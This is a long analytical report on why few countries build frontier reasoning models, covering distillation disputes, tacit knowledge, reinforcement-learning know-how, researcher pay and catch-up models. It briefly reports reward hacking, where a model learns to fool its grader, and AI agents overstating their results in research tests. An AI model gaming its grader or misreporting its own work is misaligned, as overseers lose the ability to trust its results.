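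A day earlier, Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, had denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited the company's own changes to the model's design (Li, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Li also reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who criticised K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not have produced its performance. Ball's concession is stronger evidence than Huang's denial because Ball works for a competitor.

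In a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI then widened the accusation to six companies by adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy and accuse DeepSeek of using it to train R1. Two days later, Anthropic published another report, on Chinese laboratories' handling of user data. According to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), that data had reached Claude during distillation.

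China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory as groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and had said in July that many American companies train on Chinese models' outputs, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). At least one American company, Thinking Machines, did so when it used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5 for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Distillation itself is not illegal, as AsiaOne notes.

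### What happened when access tightened

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters (via AsiaOne) that the government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Interconnects does not expect changes in access to decide the balance between open and closed models.

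*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new safeguards in October 2026, including limits on changing a conversation's history and stricter separation between models. By November, American companies and the US government were both restricting Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person expected new American limits on renting chips abroad to push the release into 2027. If this single anonymous source is right, distillation matters enough to delay a leading laboratory. Later delays will be hard to attribute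 to either restriction, because the two arrived within weeks of each other. Z.ai did release another model, GLM-5.4, in November, so the safeguards did not stop its work.

Interconnected predicts that the loss of distillation will be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories without a large consumer business to supply data. This prediction fits the estimates better than the official American view does. A several-fold reduction in computing needs is valuable to a company with a tenth of its competitor's chips, but the company still needs the environments and training runs that distillation does not provide.

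### Which countries lack these inputs

Distillation might help explain why China is ahead of other followers. A laboratory in Seoul, Paris or Bengaluru can usually buy access to American models, but using the outputs to train a competing model would break the terms of service. If the accusations are right, Chinese companies have benefited from data that more cautious companies elsewhere did not use.

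That advantage is limited because anyone can use the outputs of strong open-weight models. Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today* that such models may even be easier to learn from, since developers can modify them. In early 2026, the best open-weight model was about four months behind the frontier. A laboratory that learns only from open-weight models therefore has a somewhat older teacher. This matters at the frontier but hardly matters for matching R1, which has itself been available as a teacher since January 2025.

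Money is a limited obstacle. At the usual prices, 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million, and Mechanize estimates that a laboratory would spend another $24 million on computing power to train on them. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, so a well-funded company in South Korea, France, Canada or the Gulf could afford this. Few could match the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending, or pay for exclusive use of the best environments in many fields at once.

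Data from users is harder to buy. The United States has plenty of it and China's large technology companies have a good deal, but most other countries have few AI products with a comparable number of users. This disadvantage should matter more as training moves from mathematics, where a program can check the answer, to everyday work, where users are often the best judges.

The remaining obstacle is skill in using the material. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing the experts who write tasks and checking their work is harder than finding them. Another said that trailing laboratories tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning, because adding examples to that stage is easy and getting large-scale reinforcement learning to work is difficult. Barber and Denain do not say which countries those laboratories are in. But if the second founder is right, a laboratory could buy the same environments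 as OpenAI and use them mainly to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning.

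## Organisations, skills and unwritten know-how

Two laboratories can buy the same environments and get very different results, because large-scale reinforcement learning takes skill. Part of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice or from colleagues and do not write down. If tacit knowledge matters enough, a country could have the papers, the chips and the training tasks and still fail to reproduce frontier results. The idea is much older than language models, and some of the best evidence for it comes from efforts to build lasers and atomic bombs.

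### A laser that nobody built from the papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at a higher pressure than earlier ones and so could be more powerful. It was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing £500 to £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the technique for building the TEA laser reached Britain by interviewing scientists at seven British laboratories and at the North American ones that had helped them. None of the people he spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. In four of the 12 transfers of information that Collins mapped, someone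 spent a long period at the other laboratory. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who knew all the details but had never built the laser.

Secrecy was one reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something but never enough for others to do it. The experts also did not know which details mattered. The builders of one version passed on equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory could not machine them that precisely. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

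If AI followed this pattern, laboratories that had only DeepSeek's paper would fail, and those with staff from a successful laboratory would not. ByteDance's first run did fail, but the company closed the gap within eight weeks through its own experiments, which looks more like reinvention. Collins allowed for reinvention, since a British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians on a more advanced version of the laser. Informal contact between researchers in China may also have helped ByteDance, and papers would not record it.

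Reinvention can take much longer in another country. Russian scientists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, but nobody in the West managed to repeat the measurements until 1999, about 20 years later. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

### Building a bomb from a diagram

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team set out to copy it but still had to repeat the same calculations and experiments. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) concludes from cases like this that redeveloping a nuclear weapon partly means reinventing it. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* lists the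 dates of the national programmes, the first five of which were as follows.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Personal contact with an earlier team | Began by copying a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
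| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

All four followers took longer than the United States, although they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. MacKenzie concedes that these times are only a rough measure of know-how, because each country also had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and their budgets differed. Britain fits the theory badly, because it took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents, even though more than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie attributes this partly to a shortage of resources and partly to other government bodies that were slow to release skilled staff.

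The first tests are also mixed evidence. Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first two tests still failed in 1953, partly because it had chosen to try something new. The first tests of the foreign programmes, however, all seem to have succeeded.

Collins and Evans argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that people can gain tacit knowledge only through social interaction. Taken strictly, this implies that a country without the right contacts could not reproduce the work, but the Soviet, French and Chinese bombs are evidence against that. Dennis concludes more cautiously in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but the programme will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

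For AI, Dennis's view implies a delay and higher spending on experiments. The delay would do more damage than it did with nuclear weapons. China's bomb was still an effective weapon even though it came 19 years after the first, but a laboratory that matches o1 several years late has an obsolete model.

### Prior knowledge and the ability to reorganise

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cite, for example, a study in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal.

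On this account, a firm's research produces new results and also helps its staff understand research done elsewhere. The harder the outside knowledge is to learn, the more research the firm must do itself. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never re-enter it, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". It can no longer judge new developments, so it sees no reason to invest, and the cost of catching up keeps growing. Hiring experts helps only up to a point, because they don't know the firm's own systems and need colleagues who can understand what they say.

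The laboratories that had trained large models before September 2024 should therefore have been the quickest to follow o1. The release dates of the first reasoning models weakly support this. DeepSeek, LG, Mistral and Cohere used their own base models and took 4 to 11 months after o1. Sarvam and the developers of K2 Think used other organisations' base models and took 8 and 12 months. The ranges overlap, and six developers are too few for a firm conclusion. Experience seems to have mattered more for what a laboratory could do alone, since Sarvam needed 18 months to release a reasoning model built on its own base model.

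Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a state adopting a new way of fighting needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Applied to AI, his adoption-capacity theory implies that a laboratory with only one of these can still fail. Meta is the obvious candidate for a rich laboratory that failed because it could not reorganise, and a later section compares its record with that of the much smaller Motif.

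### What the skill consists of

Several parts of scaling reinforcement learning can be described fairly exactly, although Khatri and colleagues call it "more art than science". One of the laser's inventors similarly spoke of a "black art", and weapons designers told MacKenzie much the same.

One piece of unwritten know-how is keeping the generating and training software in numerical agreement, so that the ratio ρ in GRPO is exactly 1 before each update. Suppose the training software consistently makes each token 0.01% more probable. For a single token, ρ is 1.0001, which is harmless. But some algorithms use one ratio for the whole answer, and over 10,000 tokens that ratio would be 1.0001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7. The team sees only that the run learns badly. The precision fix that ScaleRL adopted is easy to copy, but it was hard to suspect the arithmetic.

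Teams also have to handle stale rollouts, which are answers generated by a slightly older version of the model. Laboratories train on these because long answers take a long time to generate, and the training chips would sit idle if they always waited for fresh ones. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In the standard one, the model answers up to 384 questions, 16 times each, and the training chips work through the answers in eight batches, updating the model after each one. By the eighth batch, the answers come from a model seven updates out of date.

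In the other method, PipelineRL, the generating chips receive new parameters after every update and continue any answer already in progress. One answer can then contain text from several versions of the model, and the newer versions reuse stored calculations from the older ones. PipelineRL reached a similar performance ceiling with much less computing power. The training chips must pause if they get too far ahead, and a limit of eight updates worked best.

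Staleness also affects the choice of algorithm. As rollouts get older, ρ drifts further from 1, and GRPO's clipping more often stops a token from contributing to learning. CISPO, an alternative from MiniMax, limits the token's weight but still lets it contribute. In the same study, CISPO reached a much higher ceiling than ByteDance's version of the objective.

It is harder to write a procedure for noticing reward hacking, because the reward rises whether the model is learning to solve tasks or to fool the grader. Testing the model on held-back questions, as Khatri and colleagues did, shows whether it has merely memorised its training questions. This test does not reveal a flaw in the grader if the same grader marks both sets, so somebody has to read the rollouts and recognise what looks wrong.

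Answers that keep getting longer are often a sign that a training run is collapsing. ScaleRL's software interrupts such answers by inserting a phrase that ends the reasoning and makes the model give its final answer. If a run collapses anyway, the team can return to a saved copy of the model, but it has to decide how far back to go and what to change, and a wrong guess wastes more computing power. Even experienced teams may not find the cause, as with the unexplained collapses in some of the GSPO runs.

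Perhaps the most valuable skill is knowing which small experiments to trust. The ScaleRL formula shows how they can mislead. Suppose two recipes both start from a success rate of 0.25, with B = 1. The fast one has a ceiling A of 0.50 and makes half its gain in 1,500 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 0.60 but takes 5,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. A small experiment would favour the fast recipe, even though the slow one does better with enough compute.

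| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| 4,000 | 0.432 | 0.406 |
| 16,000 | 0.479 | 0.517 |
| 100,000 | 0.496 | 0.583 |

The fast recipe leads until about 7,250 GPU-hours, so a team that compared the two at 4,000 would choose the wrong one unless it fitted curves to the results and extrapolated them. Very short runs do not help much with this. Khatri and colleagues generally left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because including them made the curves less stable. The whole training run by Liu and colleagues in Singapore was far shorter than 1,500 GPU-hours.

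### Where researchers train and what they earn

If know-how travels with people, researchers' careers should show where it went. In a 2025 study for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston examined the careers of DeepSeek's researchers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had some experience at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China.

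This fits poorly with the view that know-how spreads only through personal contact, since time at an American university before 2024 would not have taught anyone how OpenAI trained o1. However, the study cannot rule out conversations, and one well-placed recruit can matter more than many others. Absorptive capacity fits DeepSeek better, because the company had published GRPO in early 2024, months before o1-preview, and so already had people who knew how to train a language model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning.

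The flow of people still favours the United States. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. It also reports that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with roughly $100,000 to $200,000 for junior researchers at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. People also move the other way, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, and bring know-how to followers.

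Pay is a smaller obstacle than it looks. A laboratory could employ 100 junior researchers at American pay rates for $35 million a year, a quarter of what MiniMax spent on research computing. Senior researchers cost far more, and people who want to run large experiments have a reason to move to where the chips are. Singapore has many researchers for its population, but that has not been enough to reproduce frontier results.

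### Measuring capacity beforehand

Attributing a lab's success to its organisational capacity is circular if that success is the only evidence of the capacity. After DeepSeek matched o1, for example, anyone could say it must have had the right organisation. A fair test needs measures that researchers could have taken before the result, such as on the day before o1-preview came out.

| Measure | What it would capture | Main weakness |
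|---|---|---|
| Research spending divided by sales | Investment in learning, as Cohen and Levinthal define it | Means little for startups with few sales |
| Largest training run the team had completed | Practice with problems that appear only at scale | Also reflects how many chips the team had |
| Number of staff who had worked on a large run | Tacit knowledge that people bring with them | Job titles do not show who did what |
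| Time the team took to reproduce an earlier result | Speed of learning from publications | Few results attracted enough attempts |

The last measure is probably the best because it is closest to what the theory is about and depends least on budget. Nobody seems to have collected it across many laboratories.

The second weakness in the table is the most serious. Teams learn to run large experiments by running them, which takes chips, so skill and computing power tend to go together. Separating their effects requires comparing teams with similar numbers of chips but different experience, or similar experience but different numbers of chips.

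At $3 per GPU-hour, the whole ScaleRL study would cost about $1.2 million. The newer chips it used would cost more than that rate, but the total would still be small for a government or a large company. A well-funded team could therefore have paid to gain this kind of experience, at least for mathematics and a small model. Experience with the longest agent runs would cost far more.

Years of experience may be harder to acquire. Nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie that a newcomer needed five years to become useful, though some opposed a ban on nuclear tests and so had an interest in stressing experience. In late 2024, nobody had five years' practice at training reasoning models. The leaders' head start was short, which may help explain why so many followers had a first model within a year. If Cohen and Levinthal are right that such knowledge accumulates, new entrants will find it harder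 to catch up in 2027 than they did in 2025.

A lack of skill can explain little of China's remaining gap, since Moonshot and DeepSeek have repeatedly come close to the frontier with far fewer chips. It is a more plausible obstacle for the other followers, whose laboratories have completed fewer large runs. But those laboratories also had less computing power to practise with, and the evidence so far cannot separate the effects of skill and computing power.

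### Know-how that becomes software

Tacit knowledge does not stay tacit for ever. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, manufacturers built the know-how into machines, so now a user only has to learn how to operate the machine.

Open training software could do the same for reinforcement learning. Dang and Ngo's $42 run already relied on shared code, and a programmer can now include the precision fix in a library so that users don't need to know about it. As a result, a laboratory probably needs much less skill to match R1 than it once did.

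Iraq's nuclear programme shows the limits of buying know-how as software and equipment. Iraq obtained computer programs relevant to weapons and bought specialised furnaces, high-speed cameras and a press that could shape explosives. After some 15 years it still had no bomb. An Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 was one reason, but MacKenzie identifies a lack of skilled staff as the main weakness. The equipment saved work, but the Iraqis still had to develop much of the technology themselves.

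Reinforcement learning is also changing faster than PCR did. A library contains what its developers knew when they wrote it, and its settings may fail on another model, as GSPO's clipping value did. Leading laboratories have little reason to publish tools for their newest methods, so libraries help followers reach last year's level much more than this year's.

### AI agents as a substitute for experience

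A laboratory short of experienced staff might rent AI agents to write code and run experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a summary of tests at Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) report that agents can already do software engineering for AI research, create datasets and improve a system as measured by a fixed score.

Owen and Bye tested whether agents could also invent a training method. They chose one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and gave the problem to leading models that had never seen the paper. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The best achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task.

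The result for the newer models is more relevant to followers, who have usually read the paper and need to make it work. A second experiment suggests that agents can take over the engineering part of the job. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors judged the outcome. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

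Other tests from late 2026 had similar results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research tasks, with 12 hours and H100 chips for each attempt. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard for an employee. None of these tests involved a reinforcement learning run of the size that causes the most trouble. OpenRSI, an open research project, has designed a test in which each run takes 20,864 H100-hours and the agent tries to improve on a human recipe.

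Reproducing a published method is mostly engineering, so agents should already reduce the number of skilled engineers a follower needs. They are less able to replace judgement. In Owen and Bye's tests, the agents overstated their results in their reports, and a laboratory without experienced researchers would struggle to notice this. Cohen and Levinthal argued more generally that a firm needs some knowledge of its own to judge the knowledge it gets from outside.

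Agents may not help followers catch up, because the leaders use them too. Epoch AI notes that frontier companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research. In early 2026 it thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

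## Time lags: late arrival or lasting exclusion

The obstacles described so far may be temporary. The list of countries with strong models may be short only because reasoning models are about two years old, and other countries may reach today's frontier level as their laboratories gain chips, data and experience. Or some countries may be falling further behind every year. Both possibilities fit today's short list, so telling them apart requires looking at how lags change over time.

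### How long older technologies took to spread

Economic history supports the idea that most countries are merely late. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Differences in when countries adopted technologies account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head.

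The economists inferred the dates from the shape of each country's growth curve. Use of a new technology rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so a curve that is still steep suggests a recent arrival. Comin and Hobijn (2008), a draft of the paper, dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

According to the draft, lags were also shrinking. A technology invented ten years after another had an average lag 4.3 years shorter. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore often took longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted later ones about as fast as rich countries did.

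Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The averages for single technologies ranged from 119 years for steam and motor ships to 2 years for 4G mobile networks. Even after a technology arrived, developing economies used it, on average, about half as intensively as advanced ones. Comin and Mestieri make the same distinction in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), where late arrival shifts a country's growth curve to the right and weak use shifts it down.

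Gaps between countries in technology use have usually narrowed, but slowly. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries converged by about 4% a year in their use of a typical technology. They also found that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next, so the same countries tend to be late each time.

These studies measure the use of a technology, which is much easier than making it. The aviation data record how much people fly, whether or not their country can build an airliner. The equivalent for AI is downloading a strong model, which anyone could do with R1 on the day of its release. Training a frontier model is more like building the airliner. The averages also leave out countries that never adopted a technology, because those countries have no growth curve to measure. The averages therefore cannot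 show how often countries were excluded.

### How GPT-3 spread

An earlier case from AI, GPT-3, is closer to the question. OpenAI published this large language model in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, traced how other developers produced similar models. Google's DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. Meta was the first to successfully copy GPT-3 itself, with OPT-175B, after 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent research group, had tried without success.

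Reproducing GPT-3 became cheaper with time. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's later replication, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. This supports the view that followers eventually catch up, at least when the result they are trying to reproduce is fixed.

Computing power was the main obstacle for most developers, followed by expertise. DeepMind and Google already had both, and mainly lacked the insight that such a model was worth building. That lack of insight has largely gone, since o1 and R1 attracted attention everywhere. Cottier's cases are weaker evidence about smaller countries, because DeepMind and Meta were among the best-funded laboratories in the world.

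### The parts of a lag

A follower has to learn that a result is possible, work out the recipe, gather training tasks, train the model and release it. There is some evidence on how long most of these steps take.

| Step | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that the result is possible | 0 to 9 months | OpenAI released o1-preview when it announced it, but delayed the GPT-3 paper by about 4 months. DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by about 9. |
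| Working out the recipe | About 2 months | ByteDance beat DeepSeek's score on the same base model within eight weeks of R1's release. |
| Gathering tasks and graders | No good figure | |
| Training | Under a week to 5 months | On 768 chips, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would take 5.4 days and pre-training its base model 145 days. |
| Release | Up to 2 months | DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 two months before the full release. |

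Knowing that something works can save a lot of time. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research behind it, another developer would have needed about six months to make the same discovery, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

The measured lag also depends on whether it is counted from the leader's announcement or from the release. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it on 16 April 2025. A lag counted from the release therefore omits almost four months in which followers already knew what was possible.

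A typical team may need more than the two months ByteDance took, since ByteDance had DeepSeek's paper and plenty of chips. DeepSeek took only four months for all the steps together without a description of o1's method, although it had already developed GRPO.

The longest times in the table for the recipe, training and release add up to about nine months, though teams can do some of this work in parallel. The laboratories that used their own base models released their first reasoning models 4 to 11 months after o1-preview, which is consistent with this. A laboratory that takes much longer than a year has probably spent part of that time waiting for money, chips or a decision to start.

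### A model of catching up

A follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader. Nelson and Phelps (1965), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion and Economic Growth*, proposed that countries further behind have more to learn and so catch up faster. A simple version for AI uses these quantities:

- G is the gap between the leader and the follower, in index points.
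- L is the number of points the leader gains each month.
- F is the number of points the follower would gain each month from its own research alone.
- d is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader.

The follower gains F + d × G points a month, so the gap changes as follows:

monthly change in G = L − F − d × G

The gap stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which gives the steady gap:

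G = (L − F) / d

Epoch AI's figures for early 2026, for example, show open-weight models trailing the frontier by 8 points and four months, which implies that the frontier gained 2 points a month. If a follower gains 1 point a month from its own research, it must gain another from the leader's research to keep the gap at 8 points, so d must be (2 − 1)/8, or 0.125.

The table shows how the steady gap changes with d and with the follower's own research. The leader gains 2 points a month throughout.

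| Follower's own gain per month | d | Steady gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.125 | 8 points | 4 months |
| 1 point | 0.0625 | 16 points | 8 months |
| 0 | 0.125 | 16 points | 8 months |
| 0 | 0.0625 | 32 points | 16 months |

Halving d doubles the gap, and in this example so does ending the follower's own research. A measured lag therefore cannot show whether a low d or a lack of its own research is holding a country back.

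In this model, the lag is also the combined result of the other explanations, not a separate cause. More chips and skilled staff increase F, while published papers, distillation and researchers who change jobs increase d.

A change in d affects the gap slowly. If d halved when the gap was 8 points, the gap would be only 9.0 points after two months and 12.3 after a year. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from 7 to 11 points, so measurements in December 2026 would probably not detect even a large effect from that autumn's restrictions on distillation.

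The example's inputs are rough. The follower's own gain of 1 point is an assumption, and 2 points a month is probably too fast for the frontier. The frontier's longer-run trend is about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, if the follower's own gain is still half the leader's, d falls to 0.073.

### A comparison with *Agreements Have a Clock*

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a similar equation to ask how long a leading country could pause AI development before a follower caught up. When the leader advances at a constant speed and the follower's own research does too, Gan's formula for the steady gap matches the one above.

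In Gan's model, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month, close to the 12.5% in the example. This is weak confirmation, because Gan chose the figure to reproduce a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time rather than estimating it from data. Both times come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Learning from the leader supplies half of the follower's progress in the example, but 81% of its initial progress in Gan's model. That share is very sensitive to the assumed lag. In Gan's simplified version, with the catch-up time still at 12 months, the share is 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

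Catching a leader that has stopped takes longer than the lag suggests, since the follower has less to learn as it gets closer. With constant speeds, Gan's formula for the catch-up time is:

T = ln(1 + d × G / F) / d

In the example, d × G / F is 1, so T is ln 2/0.125, or about 5.5 months for a four-month lag. In Gan's full model, the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag, and halving the rate of learning raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months.

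In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as chips accumulate and as AI systems help develop their successors, so a gap that looks stable now may change.

### When a follower cannot keep up

In the simple model, any follower that learns something from the leader eventually grows as fast as the leader, so permanent exclusion is impossible by assumption. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares this model with a version in which learning becomes harder when the leader is too far ahead.

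They measured a country's productivity as a share of the leader's. If g is the leader's own growth rate, f the follower's and c the strength of learning, that share eventually settles at one of these values:

- Learning does not weaken with distance: c / (c + g − f)
- Learning weakens with distance: (c + f − g) / c, or zero if c + f is less than g

Suppose g is 2% a year and f is 1%. A good learner with c at 4% settles at 80% of the leader's level in the first version and 75% in the second, so the two versions are hard to tell apart. A poor learner with c at 0.5% settles at 33% in the first version, but in the second it keeps falling further behind.

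Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the results favoured the second. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep up with American productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 did fall further behind. But exclusion was rarely permanent, since by 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen slightly.

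The threshold for frontier AI might depend on whether a country has a laboratory that can run large experiments, and would have little to do with average schooling. A team without such a laboratory may be unable to use what it reads, which is similar to Cohen and Levinthal's "lockout". Nobody has estimated such a threshold for AI, so the productivity study shows only that one is possible.

### The moving target

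A country can match R1 and still be falling behind. Suppose a follower starts 8 points behind the leader and gains 1 point a month while the leader gains 2. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, it reaches the leader's starting level after 8 months and the leader's month-12 level in month 32, 20 months late. It eventually reproduces every result, but the delay grows each time.

A country with a constant lag reproduces each new result after the same delay, say eight months, but never has a frontier model. Whether it counts as late or excluded depends on whether the aim is to reproduce a particular result or to be among the leaders.

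The follower is also trying to catch up with more than one company, so the frontier can keep advancing even if one of them slows down. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI.

The lag therefore has to be measured at several fixed levels of capability. At each level, it is the time between the first model to reach that level and the follower country's first model to do so. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough calculation for China.

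| ECI score | First model | Released | First Chinese model at about that level | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 7 months |
| 147 | o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 months |
| 150 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8 months |
| 153 | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6 months |

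China's lag shows no sign of growing over these four levels, so China looks late rather than excluded. The differences between the rows are too small to show that it is catching up, because each score is uncertain by several points. Counting from o3's announcement would also lengthen the second lag to 13 months. All four lags may be underestimates, since Epoch AI notes that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, tend to do worse on private tests. This bias could hide a growing lag only if the bias had also grown.

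### What lateness and exclusion would look like

If a country is merely late, its lag should stay the same or shrink from one level to the next. If it is being excluded, the lag should grow, or the country should stop reaching new levels.

The comparison should measure the gap in months, because a gap in points also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. A follower that stays four months behind trails by 8 points when the frontier gains 2 points a month and by 12 points when it gains 3. The wider gap would look like exclusion even though the follower was still four months behind.

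Measurements of lag must also include levels that a country has not yet reached. GPT-5 came out 16 months before December 2026, so a country that still has no model at that level has a lag of at least 16 months. Leaving out such cases would make followers look quicker than they are and hide the countries most likely to face lasting exclusion.

There is too little evidence to run this test outside China. The only estimate for France, a lag of roughly eight months in May 2025, cannot show a trend. South Korea's gap to the leader on Artificial Analysis' index fell from 25 points in spring 2026 to 16 in August, which suggests it was catching up. But the index changed in between, and the scores do not show how many months behind South Korea was on either date.

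## Countries that choose not to compete

A country may lack a frontier model because nobody there has tried to build one. If that is true of most countries, the small number of producers is little evidence of how hard frontier reinforcement learning is.

### Free models, capital and customers

A company gains from training its own model only if that model suits its purposes better than what it can already get. In the summer of 2026, Kimi K3, which anyone can download for free, scored about ten points higher on Artificial Analysis' index than the best model from outside the United States and China. A developer elsewhere could spend more than $100 million a year, as MiniMax did, and end up with a weaker model than Kimi K3.

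Adapting a free model takes far less computation than training one from scratch. Alibaba trained its open-weight model Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens. To make Singapore's national model, developers then trained it on 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). This took about 1/360 as much computation as Alibaba's pre-training, because training computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

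Capital is also easier to find in the United States. Private investors put $109.1 billion into AI there in 2024, about 12 times China's $9.3 billion and 24 times Britain's $4.5 billion, according to figures cited in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

These incentives can't be the whole explanation, because China faced most of them too. It attracted only about twice as much private investment as Britain, although such figures generally leave out what large companies like Alibaba spend from their own revenue. Chinese businesses are less willing than American ones to pay for language models, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding told the bank UBS in 2026. And DeepSeek trained its own base model in 2024 even though Meta was giving away a strong one.

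### Ding's case for spreading technology

According to Ding, who teaches at George Washington University, not competing could be sensible because a country's ability to produce breakthroughs first (innovation capacity) is distinct from its ability to spread them through the economy (diffusion capacity).

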